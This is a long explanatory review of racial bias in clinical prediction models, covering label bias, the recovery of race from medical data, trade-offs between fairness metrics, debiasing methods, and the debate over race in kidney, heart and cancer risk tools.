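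In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist therefore writes for the hospital executives who buy these models, and provides a checklist for auditing a model before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts.

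Other cases of possible label bias are harder to judge. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income, so the model may predict a smaller benefit for them. That prediction could be accurate, since someone who dies early of another disease does gain fewer years from screening. Whether it is biased depends on whether screening should go to the people who would gain the most years under present conditions.

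### Risk factors that relate differently to the outcome

Even with good measurements and a sound label, the same inputs can go with different risks in different groups. The best prediction that a race-unaware model can make is then a weighted average:

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ P(G = g | X = x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g)

The sum is over racial groups, each weighted by its share of the patients with inputs x. Suppose these patients are 95% White with a 10% risk and 5% Black with a 20% risk. The model will predict a 10.5% risk for all of them, which is about right for the White patients but about half the true risk for the Black patients. A larger sample with the same racial mix would produce the same prediction.

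Do and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in their prostate cancer data when they compared survival among the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk. Black patients in this group died significantly sooner than the others, and Hispanic patients lived significantly longer than White patients. The model's inputs included tumour stage and grade, other illnesses, insurance and local income. An unrecorded cause, such as worse care after the operation, could have produced the gap, and the model's errors would look the same whatever the cause.

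Heart-risk scores have had similar problems outside the populations they were built on. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* describes the American Framingham score, which worked well for White people of European descent but overestimated average risk in other populations. Researchers calibrated SCORE2, a newer European score, to the average risk in each of four European regions. In the Netherlands, it predicts less well for people of non-Dutch origin and people of low socioeconomic status, whose risk may be far from their region's average.

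### Leaving race out does not hide it

Leaving race out of a model in the hope that it cannot then treat racial groups differently is known as "fairness through unawareness". Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, object that most of the remaining data will be biased too. Several teams have also trained models to predict recorded race from data that do not state it.

| Data | Groups compared | AUC |
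|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Several racial groups | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | Several racial groups | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | Several racial groups | 0.81 |
| Nursing notes, Boston | Black and White | 0.83 |
| Nursing notes, New York | Black and White | 0.78 |
| Four vital signs | Black and White | 0.74 |

The imaging results come from Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Most radiologists assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so the researchers looked for an explanation of how the models did it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. In most cases one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole, and the models still worked on images filtered until no anatomy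 was visible. The researchers could not identify the features responsible. They also mention a smaller study of 1,296 chest X-rays, in which the AUC was only 0.66, and suggest that its training method may explain the difference.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted every explicit mention of race from the nursing notes of nearly 58,000 patients before training models to predict race. Some of the remaining clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Others may reflect how staff treat or describe people. Words for redness and bruising were associated with White patients, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive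 words for each race, the AUC in Boston was still 0.73. They also showed ten notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

Velichkovska and colleagues traced much of the information about race in vital signs to the pulse oximeter. Oximeter readings combined with heart and breathing rates predicted race with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for arterial readings combined with the same two rates. The oximeter's error differs by skin colour, so the error can help a model predict race.

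### When the ability to recover race matters

These experiments show that the data contain information about race, but not that a model trained to find pneumonia uses it. Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance", and Adam and colleagues agree that it isn't troubling on its own. A model may distinguish the groups simply because diabetes is more common in one of them, and a mortality model should take diabetes into account.

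If the label is sound, inferring race from other inputs can improve a model's predictions. In the example with risks of 10% and 20%, a model that could partly distinguish the groups this way would estimate each group's risk more accurately.

The same ability is harmful when the label records a biased decision. Adam and colleagues tested this with real notes and an invented treatment. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for the treatment. They then made the treatment less common among eligible Black patients, for example by assigning it to 70% of them and 80% of eligible White patients. They trained a model to predict the treatment from the notes, with any mention of race removed, and from whether the patient had the condition.

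With that ten-point gap in the training data, the model recommended the treatment to Black patients about three points less often. A 30-point gap in the data led to a gap of nearly ten points in its recommendations. The condition was equally common in both groups and unrelated to the notes, so the model could only have learned the difference from clues to race. The gap probably shrank because the model inferred race imperfectly, so better models could reproduce more of the bias.

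A model that infers race from other data can also make errors when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. For example, Black patients in the training data might have arrived later in the course of their illness than Black patients at the new hospital do. A model that had learned to associate clues to race with late arrival would then overestimate Black patients' risk at the new hospital. Doctors there would be unlikely to notice, given how poorly physicians did in the notes study. They would need a subgroup audit to find the error, and such audits are easy to misread.

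### A calibrated score with unequal sensitivity

Suppose a score gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 60%, and both figures are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people have a 20% risk and 500 have a 60% risk, while in group B, 800 have a 20% risk and 200 have a 60% risk. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk (with the outcome) | 500 (100) | 800 (160) |
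| People at 60% risk (with the outcome) | 500 (300) | 200 (120) |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 300/400 = 75% | 120/280 = 43% |
| Specificity | 400/600 = 67% | 640/720 = 89% |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 60% | 60% |

As with the stroke model earlier, sensitivity differs between the groups even though every predicted risk is correct, so the difference alone is not evidence of a faulty model. Most of the outcomes in group B happen to people at 20% risk because so many people in that group have that risk.

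Researchers have used several of these measures to define fairness, and the score fails three of the definitions in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group, equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, and equalized odds requires equal sensitivity and specificity.

To meet one of these definitions by raising sensitivity in group B to 75%, doctors would have to treat all 200 people at high risk and also 450 of those at 20% risk. Of those 450, 360 would never have had the outcome, and specificity in group B would drop from 89% to 39%. Doctors could instead lower sensitivity in group A to 43%, but this would leave about 214 people at 60% risk untreated.

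The conflict follows from how the measures are related. If p is the share of a group with the outcome and v is the share of flagged people who have it, then

1 − specificity = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × sensitivity

In the example, v is 60% in both groups, but p is 40% in group A and 28% in group B. If sensitivity were also equal, specificity would have to differ. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the general result that when the outcome is more common in one group than another, only a model that predicts perfectly can be calibrated in each group and also satisfy equalized odds.

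Coots and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer screening. They applied a risk model to participants in a large US screening trial, with a recommended threshold of 2%. The last two columns give the thresholds that would make the groups equal in one respect.

| Group | Screened at 2% | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold to screen 62% of each group | Threshold to miss about 15% of cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
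| White | 62% | 13% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | about 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The 2% threshold is meant to be the risk at which the expected benefit of a scan equals its expected drawbacks, which include anxiety and needless biopsies. If screening rates were equal across groups, Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would miss out on scans they could expect to benefit from, and some Asian and Hispanic people would be offered scans that could be expected to leave them worse off. Coots and colleagues conclude that equalising screening rates can harm members of every group.

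Their argument holds only if the predicted risks are accurate for each group and 2% is the right threshold for everyone. An unequal rate can still be a sign that one of these assumptions is false. For example, official US screening criteria use age and smoking history rather than a risk model, and they miss a larger share of lung cancers in Black people than in White people. Coots and colleagues caution that this comparison also ignores differences in the distribution of risk. But the risk model misses a smaller share in Black people, so the smoking criteria may well underestimate their risk.

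### What calibration cannot reveal

Suppose the outcome in the worked example is a disease, and the label is a recorded diagnosis. Doctors diagnose every case in group A but only two thirds of the cases in group B. Of the 800 people in group B with a predicted risk of 20%, 160 have a diagnosis but 240 have the disease, so their true risk is 30%. Of the 200 with a predicted risk of 60%, 120 have a diagnosis but 180 have the disease, so their true risk is 90%.

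An audit comparing the predictions with the recorded diagnoses would find perfect calibration in both groups, and no other measure calculated from the same label would reveal the problem. The same was true of the cost model, since classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label.

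Finding label bias requires a second source of information about what the label stands for. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the cost scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. In the invented example, a hospital could test a random sample of each group for the disease, including people without a diagnosis.

### Recent audits and repairs

Audits of surgical models can be limited. Ahmed's review describes one that covered 112,077 patients with colorectal cancer and four algorithms for predicting readmission within 30 days of surgery. For all four, the AUC and both error rates differed significantly between racial groups. The auditors then applied the four-fifths rule, a screening test from US employment law, which requires the ratio of two groups' rates of favourable predictions to be between about 0.8 and 1.25. The models passed when Black patients were compared with White patients and failed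 only for "Other", a mixed category with less than 6% of the patients.

The perfectly calibrated score in the worked example would fail this rule badly, because the ratio between the shares flagged is 0.4. The colorectal audit did not measure calibration, so it can't show whether any group's predicted risks were wrong. Ahmed treats the audit's results as a sign of possible inequity and notes that evidence of harm to surgical patients is still limited.

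Ahmed also collects results for several methods of correcting bias, from a study of healthcare classification in general, not of surgery. Reweighing gives some training records more weight so that race and the label become unrelated. Adversarial debiasing penalises a model when a second network can infer race from it. The exponentiated gradient method repeatedly adjusts the model to meet a fairness constraint.

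| Method | Accuracy | Ratio of favourable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.7% | 0.28 |
| Reweighing | 88.0% | 0.52 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 60.0% | 0.76 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 75.5% | 0.34 |

None of the methods reached 0.8, and the one that came closest lost nearly 17 points of accuracy. Reweighing improved both measures, but a gain of 11 points suggests the original model was poor. Another method, calibrated equalized odds, equalises one error rate by withholding information about randomly chosen patients in the group for which the model works better. Its developers consider this unsatisfactory when the stakes are high.

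Do and colleagues had more success predicting prostate cancer survival. They tried two changes to training that use race while the model learns but do not need it to make predictions. Fair DCPH adds a penalty when a group's average predicted risk differs from the overall average. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group the model currently fits worst. The table gives the C-index for pairs of one patient from the group and one from outside it.

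| Group | Original model | Fair DCPH | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Other | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.692 |

Results improved for every group except White patients. The C-index for the whole population fell only slightly, from 0.694 to 0.688 with Fair DCPH and 0.689 with GroupDRO. In the high-risk band, the differences in survival between racial groups were no longer statistically significant.

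The calibration results are less favourable. GroupDRO cut the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.518 to 0.299, but raised it slightly for White patients and from 0.363 to 0.413 for Asian patients. Fair DCPH raised the error for Hispanic patients from 0.385 to 0.490, possibly because its penalty pulls the groups' average predicted risks together even though their actual survival differs.

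The errors are also very large in all three models. The original model's overall error was 0.437, which by Do and colleagues' definition means that predicted and observed survival differed by about 44 percentage points on average. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.287, worse than the score of about 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone. The repaired models may rank patients more evenly across racial groups, but a surgeon should not quote their survival probabilities to a patient of any race.

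## Whether race should be an input when it is not the question

The retrained prostate cancer models used race during training but not to predict a new patient's survival. Most of the public dispute is about the simpler choice of whether a patient's recorded race should be an input. Both sides say they want to protect Black patients and other minorities, and both can cite tools that support their position.

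### The case for including race

*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) presents a formal argument for including race as an input. The argument has three premises: recorded race adds information about a patient's risk, better risk estimates change some decisions, and the changed decisions leave patients better off. The first premise requires only that race be correlated with the outcome among patients whose other inputs are the same.

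Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments without knowing whether a patient is ill. A doctor who knows only the average risk has to make the same choice for everyone with the same age and symptoms. A doctor who knows the risk in each racial group can choose separately for each group, and can still choose the same treatment for all of them. The extra information therefore can't reduce the expected benefit:

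average of max(V₁, V₂) ≥ max(average of V₁, average of V₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the expected benefits of the two treatments in a group, and the averages are over groups. If the same treatment is best for every group, the two sides are equal and race adds nothing. Otherwise, the gain is the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by their average benefit from the change.

Manski and colleagues also answer the objection that racism produced the differences in risk. They add to their model an earlier period in which society can pay to prevent illness. Prevention may be worth its cost, but a patient who arrives at the clinic still needs the treatment that suits their actual risk.

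The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true probabilities, that the label records the condition that matters to the patient, and that treating one patient doesn't affect another. Real models can violate all three assumptions.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) had to estimate the probabilities from limited data in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, a study of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. A model of this risk can help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient.

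The researchers used a low threshold, flagging everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. Each table cell shows the result without race, then with it. Net benefit adds credit for recurrences caught and subtracts a penalty for false alarms, and a perfect model would score 100%.

| Group | Recurrences missed | False alarms among patients without recurrence | Net benefit |
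|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |
| All patients | 7.2% → 7.3% | 68.2% → 69.9% | 65.4% → 64.6% |

Adding race made the model miss fewer recurrences in every minority group. It also corrected the model's calibration for Black patients. Without race, the model had underestimated their high risks and overestimated their low ones. But net benefit fell slightly overall, and also fell for Black patients, because there were more false alarms. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns true probabilities, because Khor and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities from data that included only 554 Black patients. The differences in net benefit are also small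 enough to be due to chance. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have given a net benefit of 67.5%, better than either model.

Evidence that including race improves calibration is more consistent. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports that a model used to plan breast screening was best calibrated for every group when it included race. Without race, it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others.

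Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* that race can also help a model compensate for uneven records. They studied family history, which helps predict colorectal cancer but is recorded with varying quality across racial groups. If relatives' cancers often went undiagnosed, "no family history" is weaker evidence that a patient's risk is low. Their race-adjusted model can account for this by weighting family history differently for Black patients.

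### What a better estimate is worth

A better estimate helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) worked out how much such changes in decisions are worth.

Let the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, or would develop it, be 1. Let c be the cost of treating anyone, including side effects, money and time. Someone with the disease then gains 1 − c from treatment, and someone without it loses c. For a patient whose risk is r, the expected value of treatment is

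r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c

Not treating is worth 0, and treating a patient at risk r is worth r − c, where c is a constant. The decision threshold t is meant to be the risk at which the two are equally good, so t − c = 0 and c = t. Treating is therefore worth r − t.

For statins, which lower cholesterol, the treatment threshold in this study was a 7.5% risk of heart disease within ten years. Suppose a patient's true risk is 8%, but a model without race estimates it at 7%, so the doctor doesn't prescribe a statin. The patient loses 0.08 − 0.075 = 0.005, or half a percent of the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease. A patient at 20% risk would lose 25 times as much by going untreated, but leaving out race would rarely lower their estimate below 7.5%.

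Coots and colleagues applied this reasoning to three established models that use race. They assumed the models' risk estimates were correct and averaged them over the racial groups to get race-unaware estimates.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Patients with the same decision either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
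| Benefit of the race-unaware model per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Further benefit from adding race per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

For heart disease, including race as an input changes the decision for about 200 people in every 10,000. Together they gain 2.0 units of benefit, or 0.01 each, which means their risks were on average only about one percentage point from the threshold.

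Some groups gain more than others, though never more than 17 units per 10,000. Black people gain the most for heart disease, because the race-unaware model underestimates their risk. Asian people gain the most for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. The race-unaware models overestimate these groups' risks, so adding race spares some people in them drugs or scans whose expected harms outweigh the expected benefits.

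These figures could be too high or too low. A race-unaware model trained from scratch, with other inputs that correlate with race, might lose less accuracy than the averaged ones did. But Coots and colleagues assumed that treatment helps every group equally, and adding race could help more if it doesn't. Small gains per person also add up. At 2 per 10,000, adding race for 100 million adults would bring as much benefit as treating 20,000 people with the disease at no cost.

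UTICalc, a tool for feverish children under two, provides a separate test of whether changed decisions help patients. It estimates the child's risk of a urinary tract infection and recommends collecting urine with a catheter if the risk is 2% or more. The original version estimated a lower risk for Black children. In 2022 its developers replaced race with previous infections and how long the fever had lasted.

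*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. Without race, sensitivity was more equal between Black children and others, and the recommendation changed for 77 of 292 children, or about a quarter. Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and seven lost one. Among the others, eight gained one and 35 lost one. But the average expected utility, on a scale based on the costs of care, was almost the same (0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without). The new inputs may have made up for the loss of race, so the comparison doesn't show what deleting race alone would have done.

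Race matters more when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. Coots and colleagues imagine a shortage in which only people with a heart risk above 12%, about a quarter of the adults studied, can get statins. Anyone wrongly placed below that line loses at least 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.045, nine times as much as the patient at 8% risk. Adding race would bring Black patients a benefit of about 80 per 10,000, on top of 533 from the race-unaware model. Some Hispanic, Asian and White patients at lower risk would no longer get statins.

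### When the label records a decision

The calculations so far assume the label is correct. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) predicted whether an emergency department would admit a patient to hospital, a label that is harder to trust. Their data cover 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019.

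Researchers trained two neural networks on the information available when a patient arrives, including age, vital signs, urgency and main complaint. One network also received race. To make sure any difference came from race and not from chance variation in training, they gave both networks matching starting weights and the same batches of data, and repeated the training 50 times.

The AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. Sensitivity and specificity changed more, as the figures without and then with race show.

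| Group | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 0.647 → 0.654 | 0.829 → 0.821 |
| Black | 28.6% | 0.535 → 0.432 | 0.886 → 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 0.489 → 0.389 | 0.899 → 0.943 |
| Asian | 31.1% | 0.580 → 0.545 | 0.899 → 0.911 |
| Other | 30.4% | 0.584 → 0.552 | 0.904 → 0.916 |

Adding race lowered the predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. These shifts barely affected how well the model ranked patients overall, but they moved many Black and Hispanic patients below the cut-off.

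Licoppe and colleagues warn that such a model could lead to missed or delayed admissions. But measured against the label, adding race made the predictions slightly better for both groups. In the test data, the model with race missed about 735 more Black patients who were admitted than the model without race, but raised about 774 fewer false alarms among Black patients who went home. For Hispanic patients, it missed about 234 more admissions and raised about 309 fewer false alarms.

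Whether the lower sensitivity is harmful depends on whether past admissions matched patients' needs. Suppose the hospital admitted 30% of the Black patients with a certain set of symptoms. Perhaps 30% needed a bed and all of them got one, or 40% needed a bed and only three quarters of them got one. The records would look the same in both cases. A prediction of 30% would be right in the first case, but in the second it would carry the shortfall over to new patients.

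The higher admission rate among White patients might likewise reflect some unnecessary admissions. The data don't show whether the doctor or the patient made the decision. A hospital could check how many of the patients it sent home died or soon came back.

Deleting race would not repair a biased label. Suppose that 40% of patients with these symptoms need a bed, whatever their race, but staff admit 40% of the White patients and 30% of the Black patients. If three quarters of the patients are White, a race-unaware model will predict 37.5% for everyone. That is closer to Black patients' true need than 30%, but it is now too low for both groups. If the model can partly infer race from its other inputs, its predictions will move back towards 40% for White patients and 30% for Black patients.

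Sometimes the direction of a possible bias shows whether it could explain a difference. Ladin and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups are often underdiagnosed. But Black people with prediabetes have a recorded risk of developing diabetes about 35% higher than that of White people with prediabetes. Underdiagnosis can't explain that gap and may make it look smaller than it is. In the Boston data, Black and Hispanic patients have lower admission rates, which undertreatment would produce, so there is more reason to suspect that the label is biased.

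### The case for removal and the kidney equation

The case for removing race is that recorded race is a crude measure that gives everyone in a group the same adjustment, that this adjustment leads to worse care for people who are already disadvantaged, and that removing it does more good than harm. The main example is the equation that estimates kidney function.

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Laboratories use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is higher when the kidneys filter faster. The equation introduced in 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces this practice to the observation that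 Black Americans had more creatinine in their blood on average and the conjecture that they had more muscle.

According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls below 20. Because of the multiplier, a Black patient's unadjusted figure had to fall below about 17.3. A Black patient could therefore start building up waiting time later than a White patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result.

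In 2020, two kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the equation, and in 2021 it recommended a new version without race. From July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, required race-free calculations for new transplant candidates. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some people involved saw removing race as an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought it was unscientific to divide patients into Black and non-Black at all.

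Researchers had fitted the old equation to direct measurements of filtration, so the dispute was not about label bias. It is also not clear that the equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function on average, as its critics often say. *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities* (Basu, 2023) cites 2021 research in which leaving out race increased the gap between estimated and measured filtration for both Black and non-Black patients. But an estimate can be right on average and still be wrong for many individuals. The old equation raised the estimate by 15.9% for every Black patient, including those with no more muscle than a typical White patient.

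A better blood test might make the choice unnecessary. Manski and colleagues describe an analysis in which race added nothing once the equation used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Basu, however, writes that some error remained even with cystatin C.

In January 2023, OPTN told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost because of the old equation. Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results among 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*). By June 2025, 21,119 people had received extra time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (epocrates, *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients*, 2026).

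The increase was short-lived, and ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reports that transplant rates have since declined. This is unsurprising for a one-time correction. The study measured the effect of returning lost time, not of using a better equation from the start. Giving some candidates more waiting time also moves them ahead of others, since there are too few kidneys for everyone. The policy may not have increased the total number of transplants, so the main argument for it is that it corrected an unfair delay.

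Doctors also use eGFR when prescribing drugs, and a lower figure can lead them to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that the race-adjusted equation helped more Black patients get metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid when the kidneys are weak. They also report fears that removing race would mean Black patients get lower doses of chemotherapy and more Black people are turned down when they offer to donate a kidney.

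One small study of diabetes drugs did not support these fears. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient* reports that the new equation had a minimal effect on doses and eligibility in an analysis of 300 Black patients, extended by simulation to 10,000 virtual patients. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free eGFR in medication decisions too.

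### Why the heart equations are a harder case

Kidney function is an awkward model for other tools, because the effect of including race varies.

| Tool | Effect of recording a patient as Black | Likely effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 kidney equation | Higher kidney function | Later transplant listing, fewer limits on drugs |
| 2013 heart risk equations | Higher risk, on average | More statins |
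| Lung cancer risk model | Higher risk | More CT scans |
| FRAX, a fracture risk tool | Lower risk | Less treatment for weak bones |
| First version of UTICalc | Lower risk | Fewer catheters |

Critics of FRAX, whose arguments Manski and colleagues summarise, say that a lower predicted risk may leave Black patients undertreated, and critics of the kidney equation make much the same complaint. With the heart equations, removing race could lead to undertreatment, because the race-unaware version underestimated Black patients' risk in calculations by Coots and colleagues.

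The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations are new equations that leave out race, which the 2013 versions included, and take account of kidney and metabolic health, which can recover some of the information that race had carried. Coots and colleagues therefore caution that their averaged models may be worse calibrated than race-unaware models built this way. Even if PREVENT were no better than the averaged version, the loss would be only about 2 per 10,000 people by their estimate, although Black patients would bear more of it than others.

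Developers can find out whether a tool should use race as an input by checking its calibration within each racial group. Ladin and colleagues regret that developers have not always done this when removing race from tools.

Some arguments for removing race don't depend on accuracy. Ladin's panel lists three possible harms of using race: it conflicts with the principle that nobody should be treated differently because of race, it can encourage the belief that races are biologically distinct, and it may weaken patients' trust in their doctors. The panel knew of no direct evidence for the loss of trust. Manski and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to exclude race should explain why doctors may use every other informative characteristic but not race, and why the social benefit of excluding it outweighs the harm to patient care. Briggs, an economist whom they quote, answers that race is unlike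 other inputs because it stands in for so many things, most of them probably social.

If, as Coots and colleagues calculate, including race changes the decision for only 2% of patients, all of them near the threshold, even moderate social harm from using race could outweigh the benefit. Ladin and colleagues, citing earlier work by the same group, accept that race-unaware prediction "may often be preferred" even when race makes the estimates more accurate.

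### Decisions about care and decisions about scarce resources

Ladin's panel proposed separate guidance for two kinds of decision. In a non-polar decision, the patient wants the most accurate estimate, because one that is too high can hurt them as much as one that is too low. For example, a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy could suffer from an unnecessary procedure or from a missed cancer. In a polar decision, the patient benefits from a score in one direction, whether or not it is accurate. For example, someone hoping for a scarce organ wants whichever score gives them priority.

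In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) had already drawn this distinction. They argued that much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from polar decisions in other fields, such as whether to grant a loan or keep someone in prison. A person can reasonably object to losing a loan because of race, but a patient who wants to know whether a statin is worthwhile has less reason to prefer a less accurate answer.

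For non-polar decisions, the panel would allow race only if its effect on predictions is statistically robust, independent of other obtainable information, and large enough to change some patients' decisions. The heart, breast and lung models meet the last condition, since race changes between 2% and 5% of decisions. But the panel also asks developers to weigh the benefit against the social harms, so a model that meets these conditions may use race but doesn't have to.

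For polar decisions, the panel recommends basing the choice mainly on whether including race would reduce disparities. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some US states used race when deciding who should get scarce treatments, on the grounds that people at equal risk should have equal priority. A model without race would have ranked some minority patients alongside White patients who were at lower risk. With the kidney equation, the same goal favours removing race, because adjusting for it delayed Black patients' access to transplants.

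The same model can inform both polar and non-polar decisions. When eGFR determines who may join the transplant list, the decision is polar. When a doctor uses it to set a dose that could be too high or too low, the decision is non-polar. A shortage can also make a non-polar decision polar. Developers therefore can't decide once for each model whether race should be an input, and a hospital that uses an existing score for a new purpose needs to consider the question again.

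Basu, a health economist, divides models in another way. A diagnostic model estimates something that is already true, such as whether a patient has gallstones. A prognostic model predicts something that has not happened yet, such as whether a patient will survive with or without a transplant.

Basu judges both by equality of opportunity, the principle that people should not have worse health because of circumstances beyond their control, such as racism or their parents' income. Differences that result from people's free choices are acceptable. Under this principle, a prognostic model can be used to compensate people for bad circumstances, for example by giving kidneys to those who would otherwise die soonest. It can instead be used to reward those likely to do well, by giving kidneys to those who would live longest with them.

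In simulations that treated race only as a proxy for social circumstances, Basu found that leaving race out of diagnostic models, or out of prognostic models meant to compensate patients, increased inequity. But including race in models meant to reward patients could increase disparities. For example, if Black patients die sooner after a kidney transplant because of poverty or poor care, allocating kidneys by accurate predictions of survival will give them fewer kidneys for the same reason.

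Ladin and colleagues object that this kind of fairness is hard to put into practice because it requires knowing which differences come from circumstances and which from choice, and ordinary medical records can't establish that. They do agree that race may need to be treated differently in models of risk than in models of life expectancy.

The two approaches can conflict over the kidney equation. Because it estimates current kidney function, Basu's rule for diagnostic models favours keeping race until a better blood test is available. For decisions about the transplant list, however, the panel's rule for scarce resources favours removing it. Basu's rule makes more sense where a more accurate diagnosis leads to more suitable treatment. At the transplant threshold, the adjustment made some people wait longer because of an average for their group, which was a heavy burden on anyone the average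 didn't fit.

### Separate models for each group

Besides including race as an input or leaving it out, developers can train a separate model for each racial group, which lets the weight of every input differ between groups.

The 2013 heart equations worked this way, with separate equations for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Official guidelines allowed doctors to use the White equations for everyone else. Asian and Hispanic patients therefore got estimates that accounted for race in principle but came from equations fitted to White patients.

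Separate models for each race also have less data to learn from. When Khor and colleagues tried them on their colorectal cancer patients, the AUC was lower in every group than with the race-neutral model. It fell from 0.76 to 0.75 for White patients, from 0.79 to 0.74 for Black patients, and from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients. The model for Asian and Pacific Islander patients had only about 60 recurrences within three years to learn from, since the group had 490 patients and a recurrence rate of 12.5%. A single model in which every input's weight could vary by race did about as badly.

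Separate models for each race can use very different inputs even when they perform similarly. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* describes models for Black and White patients that predict advanced growths in the bowel, some of which become cancer. The models shared only two inputs, age and years of smoking. Both models explained little of the variation in risk, so the differences in their inputs may be due to chance.

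A compromise is to let only a few weights vary by race. Khor's group did this in the race-aware model described earlier, which included race and let its effect depend on the stage of the cancer. Of the three ways they tried to use race, this one had the best overall calibration and the highest net benefit. Separate models may be worth trying when every group has thousands of outcomes and there is good reason to expect the inputs to relate to the outcome differently in each group.

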